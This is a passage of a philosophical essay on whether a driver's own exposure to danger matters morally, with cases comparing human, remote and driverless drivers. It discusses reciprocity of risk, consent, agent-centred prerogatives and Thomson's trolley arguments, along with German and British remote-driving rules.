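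Reputation can be a stake too, since a surgeon whose mistakes are visible loses future patients. It is a much weaker reason to take care when the gains are large enough to make up for the loss of a good name, or when the harm appears late and others can take the blame. A review by Batteux and colleagues describes an experiment in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, but the difference disappeared when they had to answer for their decisions. Accountability can also lead to worse decisions. The same review cites evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear being sued, and the choice that protects a doctor from a lawsuit is not always best for the patient.

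The driving system in D cannot fear a penalty, but its maker can lose money and customers, and can change the software. Waymo's low crash rates show that a decision-maker does not need a body to drive carefully. They do not refute Taleb and Sandis, who would say that the company has skin in the game. Selection works differently for a fleet, though, because the same fault may be present in every car, whereas a bad human driver endangers people with only one. Somebody therefore has to be able to withdraw the whole fleet quickly.

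Remote driving is a better test of the substitutes because a human still steers. *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission's advice to the British government on the law in England and Wales, warned that a driver in no danger may have less instinctive understanding that her actions have real consequences, and may have to resist the impression of playing a video game. It did not measure this effect, which would be hard to isolate on real roads. A remote driver also judges depth from a flat screen, cannot feel ice through the steering wheel and may lose the connection altogether, so a higher crash rate would not show that the lack of danger was to blame.

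The commission found that the existing law did little to make remote driving safe. Nothing clearly prevented an organisation with a high tolerance for risk from opening a remote-driving centre, as long as its vehicles were not obviously unsafe. If something went wrong, most of the responsibility would fall on the driver, even if the organisation was at fault. This is a poor substitute for sharing the physical danger. The organisation chooses the network, the screens and the length of the shifts, and a penalty that falls only on the driver gives it little reason to choose well.

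The commission proposed several substitutes for shared danger. An organisation would have to show in advance that its operation was safe enough, including its communication network, its cybersecurity, and the training, fitness and rest of its staff. In the longer term it would also need a licence. Digital Policy Alert describes two kinds, one for remote driving that supplements a self-driving system and one for remote driving on its own. According to SCL's *Law Commission says that robust regulation needed before technology is on UK*, insurers would compensate all victims automatically. Remote drivers would be responsible for their driving as other drivers are, but not for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection. Automatic compensation helps victims, but the incentive to take care would have to come from the criminal law, the licence and the price of the insurance.

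Britain has been slow to act on this. The Law Commission had recommended an early ban on remote driving beyond the line of sight without a safety driver in the vehicle, except under a special order. In August 2026 the government had still to decide whether to accept the commission's conclusions, according to the project page for *Remote driving*.

Germany has gone further. In July 2025 its official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which exempts remotely driven vehicles from some traffic law. It came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The remote driver is legally the driver of the vehicle. She must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years without a break, be an employee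 of the vehicle's keeper and have no more than three penalty points on her driving record. The authorities must also approve each vehicle and the area where it operates.

The mandatory training addresses remote drivers' detachment directly by teaching them what keeps passengers and other road users safe, partly through practice in taking those people's perspective. It is meant to instil some of the concern that a driver might get from being in the car. It is the only one of these measures that does not rely on a penalty or on excluding unsuitable people.

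Germany requires the remote driver and the control equipment to be in the country. The Law Commission advised a ban on remote driving from overseas, and New Law Journal's *Driverless cars* (2023) reports that the reason was a lack of enforcement powers. The driver's location matters a great deal once legal penalties replace physical danger. A driver who faces only fines and prosecution might escape them by living in another country, but a driver who is in the car cannot escape a crash that way.

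The first commercial uses resemble E more than F, because the car is empty. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports that a Berlin car-sharing service will be able to deliver hire cars to customers by remote control. An employer who charged its drivers for damaged cars would give them a stake, but on the bend that stake would give them a reason to brake and endanger the pedestrian. A substitute for sharing the danger therefore has to be tied to the harm that matters, and a carelessly chosen penalty could be worse than none.

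It is not yet known whether the German rules work. The ordinance requires each keeper to commission independent research on how remote driving affects road safety and remote drivers. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered, so none is likely before the end of 2028. If the reports show that remote drivers are as careful as drivers inside the vehicle, the passenger in F will have no reason based on her driver's conduct to want the driver in the vehicle with her.

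## Shared danger as fairness, and why it is not consent

A pedestrian could accept that remote drivers take as much care as drivers in the car, and that driverless taxis take more, and still think it unfair that they endanger her when she doesn't endanger them. She objects to the lack of *reciprocity of risk*. Risk is reciprocal when people impose risks of roughly the same kind and size on one another.

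### Risks given and received

The idea comes from accident law. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that victims have a right to compensation for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they imposed in return. A pilot endangers the people whose houses he flies over, but they do not endanger him, so he owes them compensation if he crashes into a house. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally. If they collide although both flew carefully, neither owes the other anything, because making them pay would only replace the risk of being hurt with the risk of having to pay for the other's injuries.

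This rule rests on a principle of equal security, which gives each person a right to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Fletcher contrasts it with a test of reasonableness, under which a victim gets no compensation if the risk did more good than harm overall. That test is close to the view that only the correctness of a decision matters. Fletcher (1986), looking back on the article, called the principles behind reciprocity Kantian and the criteria behind reasonableness utilitarian.

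Fletcher's principle concerns who should pay for harm, not who may act. He discusses a 1910 Minnesota case in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolish, but still upheld damages for the dock's owner. Similarly, a one-sided risk from driverless taxis might entitle an injured pedestrian to compensation without proof of fault, but it would not give her the right to keep the taxis off the road.

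Fletcher also allows excuses, which can depend on the decider's own danger. In one case, a cab driver escaped a gunman by jumping from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians. Fletcher thinks the risk to the crowd was excessive and unjustified, but he excuses the driver because nobody could fairly expect him to stay in the cab. This excuse applies only to someone under threat, so it might cover the driver in A if she brakes, but it could not cover the driving system in D. The excuse doesn't make the act right, and in principle it leaves the victim's claim to compensation intact.

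In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) asks when people may expose one another to risk at all, a question Fletcher's principle leaves open. Like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and he does not treat that right as absolute. It can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

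The advantage has to go to that person, not just to the public as a whole. In a later article, *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the harm it does to health. The people who live nearby bear all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money. Judged by total costs and benefits, the factory would be acceptable. By Hansson's criterion, the neighbours' right still holds unless they also benefit overall.

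### A pedestrian, a driver and an empty taxi

Suppose the chances of death in a billion ordinary encounters on the road are as follows. The numbers are invented, and with them the taxi is considerably safer than a human driver.

| Encounter | Risk that the vehicle imposes on the other party | Risk that the other party imposes in return |
|---|---|---|
| Two human drivers | 10 | 10 |
| Human driver and pedestrian | 20 | 0.2 |
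| Empty driverless taxi and pedestrian | 4 | 0 |

Like the two pilots, neither driver has a complaint against the other on Fletcher's account, and their situation meets Hansson's criterion as long as both gain from being able to drive.

A pedestrian imposes a small risk on a human driver, who might swerve to miss her and hit a tree, but the driver imposes a hundred times as much risk on her. Reciprocity was therefore already missing between pedestrians and human drivers long before driverless cars existed. Someone who objects to an empty driverless taxi because no one inside shares the risk has to object almost as strongly to a person driving to work.

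The taxi does remove what little reciprocity there was, since a pedestrian cannot kill anyone in an empty car. Whether that is less fair depends on the measure. The ratio gets worse, because with a human driver the pedestrian receives a hundred times the risk she imposes, and with the taxi she imposes none. But the difference between the risk she receives and the risk she imposes falls from 19.8 to 4, and most pedestrians would surely prefer the taxi. Even if the taxi were as dangerous as the human driver, that difference would rise only to 20.

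A taxi company could restore some reciprocity by paying people to sit in its empty cars, so that pedestrians would endanger somebody again. Pedestrians would be no safer, and the people in the cars would be worse off. Equality seems to have little value when the only way to achieve it is to harm some people and help nobody, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. If a pedestrian has a complaint about fairness, it is more plausibly about how much danger she faces than about how little the other side faces.

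Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, goes further and rejects Fletcher's principle. He finds no compelling explanation in fairness, standing or causation for why a lack of reciprocity should matter, and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. To illustrate the second, suppose two empty driverless vehicles pass the same pedestrian at the same speed, one an ambulance on its way to a patient and the other a taxi on its way to a district with higher fares. She poses no risk to either, but she has less reason to complain about the ambulance, because she might need it herself one day. This difference is a problem for Fletcher's principle but not for Hansson's criterion, which already takes into account who benefits.

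### Individuals, classes and the practice of driving

A defender of human drivers could reply that we should compare risks over time rather than in a single encounter. The driver who endangers a pedestrian this morning will be a pedestrian herself once she parks. Over a year, people who both drive and walk impose about as much risk on one another as they receive, whereas a driving system is never at risk as a pedestrian.

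Whether a risk is reciprocal therefore depends on the group in which it is measured. Fletcher recognises this. He treats keeping a pet as reciprocal within a whole community and ordinary driving as reciprocal among people who drive normally. He also suggests that negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. On that view, two drunk drivers who hit each other might owe each other nothing, although either would owe compensation to a sober driver. If people could choose the group freely, they could make almost any risk look fair.

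Comparing classes of road user is a useful check, because some people bear the danger of driving without ever imposing it on others. Young children, blind people and people who cannot afford a car are in this position. The average adult imposes about as much danger on others as she bears, but that balance does not help people who never drive. If the roads are fair to them, it must be because they benefit in other ways, such as from buses, ambulances and deliveries, or because drivers compensate them when they are hurt. This is a claim about road transport as a whole, which is the level at which Hansson's criterion applies.

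At that level, driverless cars change less than they seem to. The driving system has no interests at stake, but the people who use it do. A woman who orders a driverless taxi benefits from its empty trip to her door, while the people it passes bear a small risk. The next day she bears a similar risk when she walks past a taxi that somebody else has ordered. Passengers who also walk can therefore impose risks on one another reciprocally, just as drivers who also walk can.

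Reciprocity breaks down when the people who benefit are not the people at risk. A fleet of driverless cars might carry wealthy commuters through a district where hardly anyone can afford the fare, and its owners might live in another country. The district's residents would be in the same position as the factory's neighbours. Their complaint would be just as strong if every car had a chauffeur who shared some of the danger. The fairness of a whole practice depends mainly on who rides, who walks and who profits, and much less on whether the decision-maker in a particular car could be hurt.

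### Involved and uninvolved parties

Some people are not part of the exchange, such as a customer on a café terrace beside the road. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated and connected driving published twenty rules. Rule 9 forbids those who help create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. It also bans distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical condition, and offsetting one victim against another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable under the rule.

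Deciding who counts as involved is difficult. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, offer two definitions and do not choose between them. The first is based on rights, and counts a person as uninvolved if she would be unaffected without any action. Steering into her therefore violates her right not to be harmed, which is stronger than the right to assistance held by the people the manoeuvre would save. The second is based on the strength of people's claims. A person is uninvolved if, for example, she can legitimately expect to be safe where she is and does not benefit from self-driving vehicles. She is involved if she chose to enter traffic and ought to know its dangers.

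The café customer is uninvolved on both definitions. If the wall on the bend were a café terrace instead, swerving would be ruled out, however few people were sitting there. The pedestrian is involved on both definitions, because she has stepped into the road and the car will hit her if it does nothing.

The definitions classify the passenger in D differently. She chose to travel by car and benefits from it, so if involvement depends on claims, both she and the pedestrian are involved. Hübner and White think that harm minimisation is still appropriate among people who are involved, which favours swerving, by a margin of 0.02 expected deaths. But she would come to no harm if the taxi carried on, so on the definition based on rights, taken literally, she is uninvolved and the taxi may not steer her into the wall.

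One reply is that the distinction between harming and failing to help does not apply to a moving car. Hübner and White point out that Philippa Foot, who invented the trolley problem, thought the driver of a runaway trolley would be killing people whichever track he took. If a car is like that trolley, the taxi harms someone whether it brakes or swerves, and the passenger in D has no special protection.

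If the rights-based definition does apply, it matters who decides. The driver in A may have a right that nobody steer her into a wall, but she does not violate it by steering there herself, because people can waive their own rights. Neither the taxi in D nor the remote driver in F can waive the passenger's right for her. Swerving would then be permissible in A but wrong in D and F, even at the same odds, because the driver in A agrees to the risk and the passenger does not. The hired driver in C would be in as much danger as his passenger, but he could waive only his own right.

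### Dividing the risk in mixed traffic

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey asks how manufacturers should program driverless cars during the many years when they will share the road with human drivers. He argues that the risks of the road should fall as equally as possible on everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason to distribute them differently. Lowering everyone's risk is such a reason, and reducing total harm generally is too, even if some people do not benefit.

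Berkey illustrates the conflict with a driverless car that rounds a curve on a cliff road and finds a bus in its lane. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the cliff with 31 people aboard, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. A car that always put its occupants first would stay in its lane.

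Such cars would move danger onto people in ordinary cars, and Berkey expects those people to be poorer, since driverless cars will probably be expensive at first. If everyone could afford a driverless car, he would allow its occupants some priority, because anyone who still drove would be choosing to impose more risk than necessary. His argument therefore relies on one of Slavny's considerations, whether people could have avoided imposing the risk. He is also troubled by the sale of large SUVs mainly to wealthy buyers, and these have human drivers who share the risk, so his objection is not to machines as such.

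Equal risk and least total harm usually go together on his account, because he assesses each person's risk before anyone knows who will be in which accident. If nobody knows whether she will be in the bus or the car, a rule that minimises deaths lowers the risk for almost everyone. One exception is someone who always drives along the same cliff road in the same direction.

Berkey suggests that pedestrians and cyclists may be owed more than equal protection, because they endanger others little or not at all. It may then be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to protect several occupants. This is the part of his view closest to Fletcher's, and he says that he cannot defend it in detail. It is also in tension with his statement that reducing deaths and injuries takes priority over equal distribution. If a driverless taxi on the bend had two passengers,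 reducing harm would favour braking, while the pedestrian's smaller contribution to the danger might favour swerving. Berkey does not say how much extra danger to the occupants would be too much.

### How people and planners distribute risk

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany where a driverless car should drive between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could place the car at any of 99 positions. The closer the car was to a road user, the higher the chance of hitting them. The overall chance of a collision was very small and was lowest in the middle. Any collision would kill everyone involved. In some situations the driverless car was empty, and in others participants had to imagine riding in it.

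That makes the study an unusually direct test of shared exposure, since the choice was the same and only the decider's own danger changed. Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, although this made a collision more likely overall. For each unit increase in the ratio of passengers between the two vehicles, they moved the car about 2.2 positions when it was empty and 1.6 when they were aboard. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants understood that they were giving up safety, since 92% of the 108 people in a follow-up knew that they would be safest in the middle.

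These people were willing to accept a little extra danger for the sake of others, but the danger was imaginary and very small. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* used dilemmas with a varying number of potential victims, and reports that preferences depended strongly on whether people took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The size of the risk may explain the different results. If so, people who drive generously in ordinary traffic might still want protection on the bend.

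The evidence that people care about reciprocity is weak. When the driverless car had a cyclist on one side and a car with one person on the other, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Cyclists' greater fragility could not have been the reason, because every collision was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the lower risk cyclists impose on others could justify the extra room. There is also some doubt about how representative the sample was, because only 1,807 of 4,104 participants answered both control questions correctly and were able to continue (Krügel and Uhl 2022, a preprint of the study).

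Engineers have also tested what happens when an automated car takes other people's risk into account. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios, most at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or highway driving. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision, which can differ between the two parties. A cyclist risks more in a collision with a car than the car's occupants do, and a driver may not see a car in her blind spot whose driver can see her.

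In each scenario, the car planned its route in one of three ways. An egoistic planner minimised the car's own risk, an altruistic planner minimised the risk to others, and a collective planner minimised the average of the two. All three also optimised for progress. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car.

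These percentages have different baselines, so they do not mean that one unit of extra risk for the car saved up to three units for somebody else. The simulation also left out how other road users would react to the car. Real drivers might learn that such a car gives way and start to push in front of it.

Still, the results suggest that a car can often make other people noticeably safer while adding only modestly to its occupants' risk. The car does not need to be in danger itself to do this, because the formula already includes the risk to others. The formula also gives the car's own risk equal weight, which makes sense only if someone is inside. In E, giving the empty taxi equal weight would mean trading a pedestrian's safety against damage to a car.

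### "I face it too"

People can face a risk on fair terms without having agreed to it. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of ways to study traffic dilemmas, contains the common suggestion that people who take part in traffic thereby consent to a certain level of risk. This is plausible for drivers who could have taken a train, but much less plausible for a child who can only get to school by walking.

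Hansson's 2004 article shows that a stricter rule, requiring everyone's actual consent, is unworkable. Like an absolute right against risk, it could keep cars out of every inhabited town, and it would also let people stop their neighbours from heating with coal. Asking what people *would* agree to is not much better, because people follow different rules for choosing under risk, and there is no reason to expect them all to accept the same terms. Hansson's own criterion is attractive partly because it does not depend on anyone's agreement.

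A decider who is in the same danger as the people affected may still need their consent. Imagine a man who drives at 180 km/h with a friend beside him. She asks him to slow down, and he replies that he is risking his own life too. The risk is equal, and in a sense reciprocal, since neither of them is safer than the other. Suppose the benefit is equal too, because both want to get home early. The friend still has good reason to complain, because she asked him to slow down and he could easily have done so.

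Jonker explains that equal danger cannot settle this because people reasonably differ in how they feel about risk, and some care much more than others about the worst possible outcome. The driver may think that saving an hour is worth a small chance of death, while his friend may disagree. He shows that he accepts the risk by taking it himself, but he doesn't learn whether she does, and the simplest way to find out is to listen to her. Jonker's Participation Principle rests on this point.

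John Harris's survival lottery shows that the same gap can exist in a whole system. Hübner and White use it against the argument that people who do not know their place in a future accident should choose the rule that minimises harm. In Harris's thought experiment, a computer occasionally picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to give organs to two or more patients who would otherwise die. Suppose that 2 people in 10,000 die each year for want of an organ, and that killing 1 would save both. Everyone's yearly chance of dying, either from lack of an organ or from the lottery, falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The surgeons are in the draw too, so everyone faces the same risk and gains from the scheme. A surgeon could truthfully tell an unwilling donor "I face it too", but that would not help justify the killing. If Hansson's criterion is to exclude the lottery,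 "equitable" has to mean more than giving everyone equal odds.

The best-known case in which sharing the danger matters morally comes from medical research. In their 1947 verdict on Nazi doctors, American judges set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code. Point 5 rules out any experiment expected to cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects.

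The exception for doctors who join their own experiments has some merit. A doctor who takes the drug herself gives good evidence that she believes in the experiment and has thought hard about its dangers. She also cannot be treating her subjects' lives as worth less than her own, as the doctors on trial had done. Sharing a risk can therefore rule out one kind of exploitation, in which some people benefit from a risk that only others bear.

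But the evidence has limits. A doctor may be sincere but reckless, or may risk her life for fame that her subjects will not share. The Code itself qualifies the exception with "perhaps." More importantly, point 1 makes the subject's voluntary consent essential, with no exception for experiments in which doctors take part. Point 5 at most allows a more dangerous experiment on people who have agreed, so a doctor who has injected herself still may not inject somebody who has refused.

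If the driver in A brakes on the bend, she cannot tell the pedestrian "I face it too", because braking endangers only the pedestrian. The hired driver in C can say this to his passenger, since they share the danger of the wall. If he swerves, nobody can accuse him of being generous with another person's life while keeping his own safe. The passenger in F could accuse the remote driver of that. This is a real difference between the two cases, but it isn't a difference in consent, since neither passenger has agreed to be driven into a wall. If the company had explained when they booked that its cars swerve whenever this lowers the expected number of deaths, a passenger who accepted that rule would have agreed to the risk as fully in F as in C.

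## What drivers may do to save themselves

If the driver in A brakes, she does not share the pedestrian's danger, but she can still argue in her defence that swerving might have killed her. Whether she is right to do so depends on whether a person may give her own life more weight than a stranger's when she is the one choosing.

On the correctness-only view, the driver in A may not brake to save herself, because that view counts only *agent-neutral* reasons, which apply to anyone who can act on them. An *agent-relative* reason applies to a particular person because of her own connection to what is at stake. The pedestrian's danger is an agent-neutral reason to swerve, and it applies equally to the driver in A and the remote driver in F. But only the driver in A also has an agent-relative reason to brake, because the life she would risk by swerving is her own.

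### Extra weight for one's own life

Scheffler (1994, first published 1982) defends an *agent-centred prerogative* in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, a permission to give one's own life and projects more weight than an impartial observer would give them. Bennett (1989) points out in *Two Departures from Consequentialism* that the permission extends beyond self-interest to anything a person naturally cares about, including someone else's well-being. It might therefore cover a mother's concern for her child, though permission to favour the child is weaker than a duty to do so.

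A simple version of the rule uses a multiplier, *M*. A person may decline the act with the best overall results as long as the loss to others is no more than *M* times what she would lose by doing it. If *M* is 1, she has no prerogative and must always do what is best overall. If *M* has no upper limit, she may always put herself first. In A, the pedestrian loses 0.10 if the driver brakes, and the driver loses 0.08 if she swerves. Since 0.10 divided by 0.08 is 1.25, she may brake if *M* is 1.25 or more.

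The required multiplier grows quickly if more people step into the road. Suppose braking gives each of them a separate 10% chance of dying.

| Pedestrians in the road | Expected deaths from braking | Expected deaths from swerving | Smallest *M* that permits braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 12.5 |

No one has a method for working out *M*, but judgements about other cases put limits on it. If a person need not give up her life to save five strangers from certain death, as many philosophers believe, *M* must be at least 5. An *M* of exactly 5 would allow the driver to brake for four pedestrians but not for five. The prerogative never requires her to brake, so she may always swerve in A.

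Awkwardly, the rule depends only on the ratio of the two risks. If both risks on the bend were a thousand times smaller, 0.01% for the pedestrian and 0.008% for the driver, the ratio would still be 1.25. A driver who may refuse an 8% chance of death could then also refuse a 0.008% chance, although the second refusal seems much harder to defend. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raises a different objection to Scheffler's account, but the remedy it proposes, a prerogative that does not tie costs to reasons in a fixed proportion, might help here too.

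### Kagan's objection

Shelly Kagan thought Scheffler's defence of the prerogative failed. The best-known objection, in Kagan's *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, is that a rule of this form permits too much. Under such a rule, whether an agent may act depends on how her loss would compare with other people's, regardless of whether she harms them or merely fails to help them.

Suppose a lorry drifts into a driver's lane, and she has an 8% chance of dying if she stays where she is. She can escape by mounting the pavement, but this would give a walker there a 10% chance of dying. The best act overall is to stay in the lane. The walker's risk is 1.25 times the driver's, the same ratio as in A, so any multiplier that lets the driver in A brake also lets this driver save herself by running into someone on the pavement, which hardly anyone would accept.

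This objection applies especially to Scheffler because he accepts prerogatives but doubts that anyone can justify restrictions. Muñoz explains in *From Rights to Prerogatives* that restrictions forbid us to harm others, while prerogatives permit us not to harm ourselves. The natural reply to Kagan is to bring restrictions back, so that a person may refuse to take an 8% risk to help someone but may not harm someone to escape the same risk. A milder version uses two multipliers, perhaps 5 for withholding aid and 1.1 for doing harm. The driver facing the lorry would then have to stay in her lane, because 1.25 is more than 1.1.

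Either version answers the objection, but both cast doubt on whether the driver in A may brake in lane. If braking in lane is a way of harming the pedestrian, it is impermissible, just as mounting the pavement is.

### What braking in lane does to the pedestrian

On the bend, the driver's own car endangers the pedestrian, whereas in the usual examples of withholding aid the danger comes from somewhere else, such as a river in which a stranger is drowning. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, agreed with Foot that the driver of a runaway trolley kills the people he runs into. She later made the same point about a car, in an example that Kamm (2013) quotes in *Who Turned the Trolley?* A driver's brakes fail with five people ahead, and he can steer right and kill one person or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel and runs into the five, he cannot plausibly claim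 that he only let them die. Thomson concluded that he has a duty to steer left.

If the pedestrian on the bend dies, the driver has done harm and not just failed to help, because the car caused the death, even though the pedestrian had a nine in ten chance of surviving. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless go further, according to Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays he edited, and treat imposing a risk as itself a kind of harm.

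There is still an argument in favor of the driver in A. Kamm points out that a person who starts a threat and later fails to stop it may, at that later moment, only be letting people die, even though she will also have killed them because of what she did earlier. In Kamm's example, a driver sets a trolley going, falls off and lands beside a switch, where he must choose between letting five people die and killing one. Someone might describe the driver in A similarly. She began to endanger people when she set off, and on the bend she only declines to rescue the pedestrian from an existing danger. But this description fits her less well than the man beside the switch, because she is still controlling the car.

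A better defence accepts that braking does some harm and distinguishes between ways of doing harm. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen discusses a human driver called Sherry whose car goes out of control and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can avoid him only by steering into a ravine, which could kill her. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong for her to steer *at* Peter to save herself, but that it may be too demanding to require her to steer *away* from him at that risk. He leaves open whether she has this permission. If she does, so does the driver in A, but not the driver who mounts the pavement to escape a lorry. That would answer Kagan's objection without requiring the driver in A to hit the wall.

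Roger Crisp has suggested on the blog Practical Ethics that the driver should swerve because philosophers disagree about whether she has to. He considers a child who blocks the entrance to a tunnel, so that the driver must either hit the child or steer into the wall and die. Some people will think that driving on is unjust killing and others will think it is permissible, but few will think it wrong for the driver to sacrifice herself, so she minimises her chance of acting wrongly by swerving. But this reasoning would abolish almost every prerogative to refuse a sacrifice. It is rarely wrong to give a large sum to save a stranger, and some philosophers think it is wrong not to, so a person who wanted to be morally safe would have to keep giving. If people are permitted to refuse great sacrifices, that permission must still apply when there is some doubt about whether they have it.

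### Making someone else pay

So far the driver has had to choose between herself and the pedestrian. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson asked what a person may do to a third party if he would not make the sacrifice himself. She had long thought that a bystander was permitted to turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and towards one. She changed her mind after considering a bystander who can do nothing, turn the trolley onto one workman, or turn it onto himself.

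1. The bystander may not kill the workman to save the five if he could save them by killing himself instead.
2. He does not have to kill himself to save them.
3. So if he decides not to kill himself, he must let the five die.
4. Now remove the track that leads to him. If he would not have turned the trolley onto himself, he cannot decently make the workman pay a price that he would have refused to pay.
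5. If he would have turned it onto himself, the workman still need not be so generous and has not agreed to die.
6. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman, whether or not he would have sacrificed himself.

Step 4 makes the permission depend on who is at the switch. On its own, it would let a heroic bystander turn the trolley but not an ordinary one, even though the act, the odds and the deaths would be the same. Step 5 removes this difference by forbidding the heroic bystander from turning it as well.

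Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, attacks both steps. Against step 4, he imagines someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five people. That person may have no decent claim to blacken somebody else's toenail, but he ought to do it if this is the only way to save the five. Similarly, a president who avoided the draft when young may be a poor person to introduce one, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. Shaver concludes that a bystander's unwillingness to die for the five shows a flaw in his character but does not make his act wrong. He adds that if unwillingness did disqualify the bystander, he could hand the switch to somebody who would have died for them.

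Shaver thinks step 5 is little better. Most people already knew that the workman had not consented, and they still thought the bystander could permissibly turn the trolley. And if consent is decisive, Thomson did not need the three-option case.

Kamm's main reply is that imposing a loss on someone is different from demanding that he volunteer for it. Suppose a bystander can put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and hit one other person. Kamm thinks he may do this even if he would not put up the shield when the trolley would bounce towards him, and she thinks he need not put it up in that case. The victim need not cooperate either, and may send the trolley back if he can. So in Kamm's view, each person may refuse to give up his own life but must accept that others may impose the same loss on him. She also thinks step 1 is false.

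William FitzPatrick raised two further objections in 2009, which Shaver summarises. The first is that cases in which it is clearly wrong to make someone else bear a burden do not settle what to do when the harm is a side effect of diverting a threat. The second is that respecting the workman as an equal need not rule out killing him in this way. Shaver thinks Thomson can reply to both, because she relies directly on our judgement about trolleys and not on other cases or a general principle of respect. *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (FitzPatrick 2023) argues that Thomson's original view was right. As Lillehammer describes it, FitzPatrick's account bases the bystander's permission on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of innocent deaths in public spaces. Such a norm would apply to the bystander whether or not he would have turned the trolley on himself.

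Some evidence suggests that Thomson's case changes people's minds. In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, Di Nucci asked 152 people whether they should turn the trolley onto one person to save five. Of those who answered this question first, 67% said yes, compared with 39% of those who had just considered the three-option case, with themselves on the third track, and 56% of those who had considered a version with a stranger there instead. Di Nucci takes this as support for Thomson. But only the comparison between the last two groups isolates the effect of self-sacrifice, and a standard test gives *p* ≈ 0.09, so that difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier survey by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser found that only about 18% of people would do nothing in the three-option case, although Thomson's argument would lead us to expect many to do so.

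Suppose the driver in A could also swerve the other way, onto a pavement, with no danger to herself and an 8% chance of killing a walker. The wall and the pavement both carry 0.08 expected deaths, so on the correctness-only view they are equally good and both are better than braking. But it would surely be wrong for her to choose the pavement. Thomson's first premise explains why, since the driver could take the risk herself. Kamm rejects that premise, but she would probably agree about the pavement, because her defence of turning the trolley concerns five lives against one. She doubts that a driver already heading towards one person may even toss a coin to decide whether to turn towards another. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a strict rule of this kind for driverless cars, that they should not swerve if that would put others at risk.

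### Giving up one's own claim to safety

The driver can waive her own claim to safety but not the walker's, which explains the difference between the wall and the pavement even without Thomson's argument. Such a claim gives its holder some control over what happens to her body and life, and the power to waive it is part of that control. The claim would give her very little protection if someone else could waive it without her authority.

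Muñoz uses this power to explain prerogatives themselves. He argues that familiar rights against other people cannot explain them, and that a person must also have rights against herself, which she can waive. On this account, the driver in A may refuse to swerve because she has a right not to be driven into a wall, even by herself. She may also swerve, because she can waive that right.

Suppose the pedestrian's risk from braking were only 6%. Swerving would then be worse overall, since it would replace 0.06 expected deaths with 0.08, and on the correctness-only view the driver would have to brake. Yet if she chose the wall to spare a stranger, few people would accuse her of wronging anybody. A right that she can waive explains why she may do this, but a multiplier does not, since a permission to give her own life *extra* weight does not obviously allow her to give it less.

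The hired driver in C may be willing to bear his own share of the danger, but his passenger has not agreed to bear hers. He might reason that, since he accepts his own risk, only her 0.08 should count against the pedestrian's 0.10, and that he should therefore swerve. Swerving would be generous to the pedestrian, but it would wrong the passenger unless something else justifies the danger to her. That would be so even if he owed her no further duties as her driver.

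This wrong does not always settle what the driver may do. If three pedestrians were in the road, braking would result in 0.30 expected deaths. Kamm's account is compatible with the view that the driver could then impose an 8% risk on his passenger without her agreement, if he had a good enough reason. The account also suggests that she would do nothing wrong by grabbing the wheel.

### Careful drivers and speeding drivers

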